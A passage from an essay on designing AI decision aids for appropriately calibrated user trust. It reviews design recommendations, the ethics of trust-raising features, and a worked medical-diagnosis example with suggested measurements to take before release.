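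Repeated-session experiments also can't show what happens when a poor first impression makes people stop using an aid. The researchers expected the coffee drinkers back every week whatever they thought of the machine, and the website experiment excluded people who didn't complete all four days. In a hypothetical case outside the laboratory, 100 people try an attractive aid and 100 try an equally accurate plain one, and after a week 60 still use the attractive aid and 40 the plain one. A month later, the remaining users might trust the two aids equally, so a survey of them would find no remaining effect of appearance on trust, even though the attractive aid still had 50% more users.

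To measure this, researchers would have to randomly assign people to different interfaces for the same AI model, keep the model unchanged for several weeks, and follow everyone, including those who quit. They would also need to record which answers were right. Without that record, they could tell that people kept using the attractive version, but not whether they had learned when to reject its advice.

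## Design recommendations and whether they improve calibration

Designers have to choose an interface long before anyone could finish a study like that. Researchers have offered them advice, including a table in Hoff and Bashir's review that covers all five features. Based on the experiments in earlier sections, the last column of the table below labels each piece of advice "information" if following it could help users tell when the system is right, or "acceptance" if it mainly makes them readier to accept all of the system's output.

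| Feature | Recommendation | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Make the system more human-like, allowing for users' age, gender, culture and personality | Acceptance, if anything. The face looks the same beside right and wrong answers. |
| Ease of use | Simplify the interface | Mostly acceptance, though a clear screen also prevents misreadings. |
| Ease of use | Make feedback more noticeable | Information, if the feedback differs between good and bad output. |
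| Communication style | Use politer wording, and give on-screen characters trustworthy-looking faces | Acceptance at best. Experiments on politeness conflict. |
| Transparency and feedback | Keep users informed of the system's reliability and what affects it | Information, especially if it changes from case to case. |
| Transparency and feedback | Test how users read reliability information in different formats | Neither by itself, but it shows whether the information gets through. |
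| Transparency and feedback | Explain errors that come early or on easy-looking tasks | Acceptance, unless users can recognise where the error will recur. |
| Level of control | Make highly automated systems more transparent | Some of each. People accept more right advice but don't clearly reject more wrong advice. |
| Level of control | Find out how much control different users want | Mostly acceptance. People use a system more if they can edit its output, but they edit the wrong cases. |

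Hoff and Bashir say most of these recommendations are meant to increase trust. The main exception is continuous information about reliability, which they recommend to promote appropriate trust and improve performance. A designer therefore needs to find out whether users trust the system too little before following the rest of the advice.

Ekman and Johansson give a sensible reason for the advice about easy-looking tasks, which is that users who see a system fail at something basic may conclude that it can't handle anything harder. But an explanation can also keep people relying on a bad system, as it did with the soldier-spotting aid.

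Giving people control can help more than the table suggests if it keeps them in practice. Lee and See describe a flight simulation in which people monitored an automated engine display while doing other tasks. Those who took over the monitoring for ten minutes were substantially better at detecting the automation's failures afterwards. Adjustable automation is less certain to help. *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* points out that workers can use it to match the machine's level of control to their trust, but this helps only if their trust is about right.

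### Lee and See's advice

Lee and See tell designers to aim for appropriate trust instead of greater trust. They recommend showing operators how the automation has performed, how its performance depends on the situation, what it was built for and some of the intermediate results behind its output. They also recommend training operators in how reliable it is and correcting workplace gossip about it. Hoff and Bashir recommend making systems more human-like, but Lee and See want designers to evaluate any human-like feature carefully.

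Nearly all of these recommendations involve giving users information. The most useful information is probably how the automation has performed in different situations, because users can compare the present case with those.

Lee and See also suggest using appearance to signal reliability. In one experiment they cite, a brighter display marked the more reliable sources, and people gave those sources more weight. Designers might also use a more artificial voice when a system is less dependable. *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* reports an experiment in which some participants heard advice in a voice whose inflection carried information about likely failures, while others heard a monotone or meaningless inflection. Discrimination (d') improved over the experiment only in the group that heard the meaningful inflection.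 A human-like feature can therefore help people spot errors if it changes when the system is likely to be wrong.

Lee and See also suggest simplifying the algorithm, even if it then performs somewhat worse. Suppose a complex aid is right on 90 of 100 two-option decisions, but users find it hard to understand and accept 80% of its right advice and 70% of its wrong advice. They get 75 decisions right. If a simpler aid is right on only 85, but users can follow its reasoning and accept 92% of its right advice and 30% of its wrong advice, they get about 89 right. Accepting everything from the complex aid would still be slightly better, at 90, so the simpler aid is the better choice only if users are unwilling to do that.

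### A framework for automated cars

Most recommendations don't specify when to follow them. In *Designing for Appropriate Trust in Automated Vehicles*, Ekman (2020) summarises a framework he developed with Mikael Johansson and Jana Sochor that does specify this. It divides a driver's experience into a period before first use, a learning phase, a performance phase in which the driver knows how the car behaves in a particular setting, and a relearning phase when the setting changes. For example, a driver who knows how the car handles the drive to work may not know how it handles a busier route.

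The framework recommends telling drivers what the car is about to do and why, when its sensors are working less well, and what caused an error. It also recommends training, shared goals, personal settings, a human-like name and voice, and an air of expertise. Of these features, the sensor warnings most clearly give drivers information. The name, voice and air of expertise are likely to affect only acceptance. Information is more useful when it is well timed, since drivers need most of it while learning or relearning the system.

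Even good information can be hard to present. Ekman and Johansson cite research suggesting that fading a display's colours isn't enough to show that a system is less certain, and that a sound or vibration should accompany the fading. In another study, telling drivers both what the car was doing and why was the safest option but could make them anxious.

The researchers based the framework mainly on a literature review, but also on observations and interviews of nine people who drove a partly automated car on a quiet road. This helped them check which factors and phases matter, but they didn't test whether drivers of a car designed with the framework know better when to take over.

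In a later experiment that Ekman describes, 18 people rode in a car that seemed to drive itself, while a hidden driver in the back made it behave either defensively or aggressively. Driving style affected trust, mainly through how predictable it made the car, but also through how respectful the car seemed. A car that slows early for a pedestrian shows that it has detected her, and it also seems considerate. Passengers may be right to trust the car more because it detected her, but its apparent consideration tells them little about what its sensors will miss.

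### Recent guidelines for AI

*Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (2026) starts with the principle of setting accurate expectations, for example by telling people before they use an AI agent what it can do and how conversations with it break down. Such a warning gives users information if it is specific enough for them to recognise a breakdown. In the skin cancer experiment, a general warning that the AI system was fragile did not make people trust it less.

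Its next principle is to fit human-likeness to the task and context, because more human-likeness is not always better. *I don't like things where I do not have control* (2025) uses guidelines for robots and AI, based on European Union concepts, in a study of automated vehicles. These guidelines also call for an appropriate level of human-likeness, but designers still have to work out what that level is. *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), a study of a chatbot's personality, concludes that human-likeness increases engagement and trust but also encourages misplaced trust.

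In *Six Guidelines for Trustworthy, Ethical and Responsible Automation Design*, Jelínek, Schlicker and de Visser (2025) set a stricter goal: users should rely on a recommendation only when it is correct. They want designers to provide cues that let users judge a system's trustworthiness accurately. Their guidelines are based partly on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation. Grice held that people expect a speaker to be truthful, relevant and clear, and to say as much as the listener needs. A decision aid that gives a long, confident explanation for what is little more than a guess would violate those expectations.

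The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Policy on AI Guardrails* calls for systems to label AI output and name its sources, so that users can judge its reliability. Users can find out which answers are wrong by reading the sources, but not from the label.

### The case for raising trust by design

Designers may reasonably want to increase trust when an aid is right more often than its users but they ignore much of its advice. A friendlier design that leads users to accept more of the advice will then improve their decisions on average, even if it doesn't help them tell good advice from bad. Letting people edit a model's forecasts helped them in this way.

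*Brains or Beauty* gives a psychological basis for this approach. It distinguishes cognitive trust, based on evidence of an agent's competence, from affective trust, which designers could build through the agent's other qualities, such as attractiveness. But a charming manner builds trust just as well when the agent is incompetent. Richard Pak, who led the diabetes study, described a narrower goal to Medical Xpress (2012), saying that people should trust and use only reliable aids.

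The argument requires the aid to be more accurate than the person using it, and users differ in accuracy. Suppose an aid is right 80% of the time, a trainee 70% and a specialist 90%. A friendly face leads each of them to accept the aid's answer in ten cases they would otherwise have decided alone. On average, the trainee gets one more case right and the specialist gets one more wrong.

Users also have to be under-using the aid. Some people are, but in the drone experiment, when a robot that was guessing disagreed with people's decisions, they reversed more than half of them. The design also has to change what people do as well as their trust ratings, and the realistic navigation display apparently didn't change what people did.

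A design that improves decisions at launch may later make them worse. Suppose users are right 80% of the time on their own and accept 60% of an aid's answers with a plain design or 80% with a friendly one, regardless of whether the answers are right. While the aid is 90% accurate, users get 86% of cases right with the plain design and 88% with the friendly one. If an update lowers the aid's accuracy to 70% but leaves the interface and acceptance rates unchanged, those figures fall to 74% and 72%, so the friendly design now leads to worse decisions than the plain one.

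Users would probably notice a change in an aid's reliability eventually, but perhaps not soon. Lee and See describe trust as having inertia. After a fault, it changes along an exponential curve, quickly at first and then more slowly. Suppose users close a tenth of the gap between their trust and the aid's new reliability each time they learn whether an answer was right. After ten such results, about 35% of the gap remains. If they learn whether the aid was right for only one answer in ten, closing the gap by the same amount takes 100 answers. Lee and See also report that trust holds up better when reliability starts high and declines than when it starts low and improves.

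Inertia is also an argument for raising trust. People who have switched off an automatic controller can't see that it has improved, so they may never go back to it. A more inviting design could persuade them to try it again, but a notice describing the changes and the new test results could do so while also giving them a reason.

The aid's accuracy can also fall without an update, for instance when a hospital starts using it on patients unlike those in its training data. In Ekman's terms, the doctors are then back in a learning phase and need new information about what the aid can do.

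### Is it manipulation?

A design that improves decisions may still be objectionable if it works by influencing people in ways they don't notice. Lee and See mention research in which some people considered it manipulative to add photographs to a website to gain their trust. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) holds that trust needs a justification and should not exist for its own sake. A photograph of a doctor who had nothing to do with a medical app does not justify trusting the app.

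The usual reply is that no interface is neutral. Replacing the picture of the doctor with gears may make the app seem precise or cold, and leaving the screen blank may make it seem serious or unfinished. Users will trust each version to some degree, so the designer can't avoid influencing them and might as well choose the version that leads to the best decisions.

Designers can't avoid influencing trust, but some kinds of influence are easier to defend than others. The picture of the doctor is misleading in a way that a pleasant colour scheme is not. EU-OSHA, the European Union's workplace safety agency, gives the example of a social robot that has eyes and ears but can process only written text. People may find such a robot frustrating, and the agency warns that misjudging what a robot can do puts workers at risk when the task is physically dangerous.

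Designers can also ask whether a feature would still work if users knew why it was there. A confidence figure would work just as well if users were told it was there to help them decide which answers to check. A photograph captioned "we added this doctor because people then accept more of our answers" would probably lose much of its effect.

Ekman and Johansson report that, in one set of studies, trust was most appropriate when people didn't see the system's obvious errors but did see a continuous record of its performance. Hiding errors seems dishonest, even if people tend to overreact to the ones they see. Showing the errors alongside the full record would be more honest, and designers should at least test whether that works as well before hiding errors.

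*Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) recommends making irrelevant but prominent cues less noticeable while people are forming their trust, and drawing attention to relevant ones. For instance, if a site looks professional only because its makers used a template, a note could remind users of that.

How much this matters depends on the product. Sheridan contrasts an espresso machine, which a buyer might return because of its gaudy design, with the automatic shutdown of a nuclear reactor, where reliability is critical and nearly everything else is irrelevant. Making an espresso machine charming does little harm. But the seller of a medical aid may gain from greater acceptance even when patients don't, which is a good reason not to choose its design by what sells best.

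### A medical aid with two problems

In a made-up example, doctors use an aid to diagnose rashes in 1,000 patients, of whom 900 have common conditions and 100 have rare ones. The aid is right in 95% of the common cases and 40% of the rare ones. The doctors alone would be right in 85% and 60%. They should therefore follow the aid on common conditions and their own judgement on rare ones.

In practice they do nearly the opposite. They accept its advice for only 60% of patients with common conditions, because they trust their own judgement when a rash looks familiar. They accept it for 80% of patients with rare conditions, which puzzle them. For simplicity, suppose that within each group they accept right and wrong advice equally often, and that when they reject the advice they are right at their usual rate.

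The team that makes the aid considers two changes. A friendlier face would raise doctors' acceptance of its advice to 80% for common conditions and 92% for rare ones. A warning flag would appear when a rash looks unlike those in the aid's training data. The flag is imperfect and would appear for 80% of rare conditions and 10% of common ones. Doctors would accept 20% of flagged advice and 90% of the rest.

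| | Accepts right advice | Accepts wrong advice | Common conditions correct (of 900) | Rare conditions correct (of 100) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 61% | 71% | 819 | 44 | 863 |
| Friendlier face | 81% | 87% | 837 | 42 | 879 |
| Warning flag | 81% | 55% | 840 | 53 | 893 |

The face adds 18 correct diagnoses of common conditions and loses 2.4 of rare ones, a net gain of about 16. But it does more harm than good if missing a rare condition is more than 7.5 times as harmful as missing a common one, which is plausible if the rare ones include cancers. A colder design that lowered acceptance by the same number of percentage points would gain 2.4 correct diagnoses of rare conditions and lose 18 of common ones. No degree of friendliness fixes both problems, because the doctors need to accept more advice for one group and less for the other.

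Telling the doctors that the aid does badly on rare conditions wouldn't be enough either, since they don't yet know which patients have one. The flag helps because it appears before the diagnosis and depends on something the aid can measure.

The flags could stop working, however, because 90 of the 170 are on common conditions and doctors might learn to ignore them. If doctors came to accept 90% of flagged advice as well, the number of correct rare diagnoses would fall from 53 to 42, but a team that tracked only total accuracy would hardly notice, because total correct diagnoses would fall only from 893 to 888.

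### What to measure before release

The team should first measure how often the aid is right and how often its intended users are right without it, separately for each important type of case. Without both figures, nobody can say whether users should rely on the aid more or less.

It should then record how often users accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice, for each type of case and for both novices and experts. Trust ratings cannot replace these measurements, because what people report may differ from what they do. *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right* (2017) describes an experiment in which feedback on performance raised people's reported trust, but their behaviour did not match it.

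Getting enough wrong advice into the test is difficult. The medical aid gives wrong advice to 105 of its 1,000 patients. To estimate how often doctors accept wrong advice to within 5 percentage points, the team would need about 380 decisions on cases with wrong advice. That would take about 3,700 ordinary cases, and more if each doctor sees many of them. Adding extra errors would reduce the number of cases needed, but doctors who saw the aid fail so often would become warier than they would be in practice. One compromise is to run a smaller test with extra errors and check the results against a longer trial at the normal error rate.

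The test should also vary the aid's quality behind the same interface. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* describes this kind of check, in which researchers change the quality that a cue is supposed to reflect and measure whether trust changes with it. For the medical aid, some doctors could use the real flag and others a flag that appears at random for the same number of patients. If each flag had the same effect on acceptance as before, the random one would lead to about 880 correct diagnoses, more than the original design. But only 44 of the rare diagnoses would be correct, so the comparison would show whether the real flag was working as intended.

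To prepare for updates, the team could make the aid less accurate partway through a simulated trial and count how many cases pass before users accept its advice less often. If users take hundreds of cases to adjust, the team needs a way to warn them when accuracy falls.

Users should have their normal workload during all of this. Lee and See report that people caught almost all of an automated system's failures when monitoring it was their only task, but that people who also had other tasks, including experienced pilots, could miss them. A doctor who examines one rash at a time in a quiet room may catch errors that they would miss in a busy clinic.
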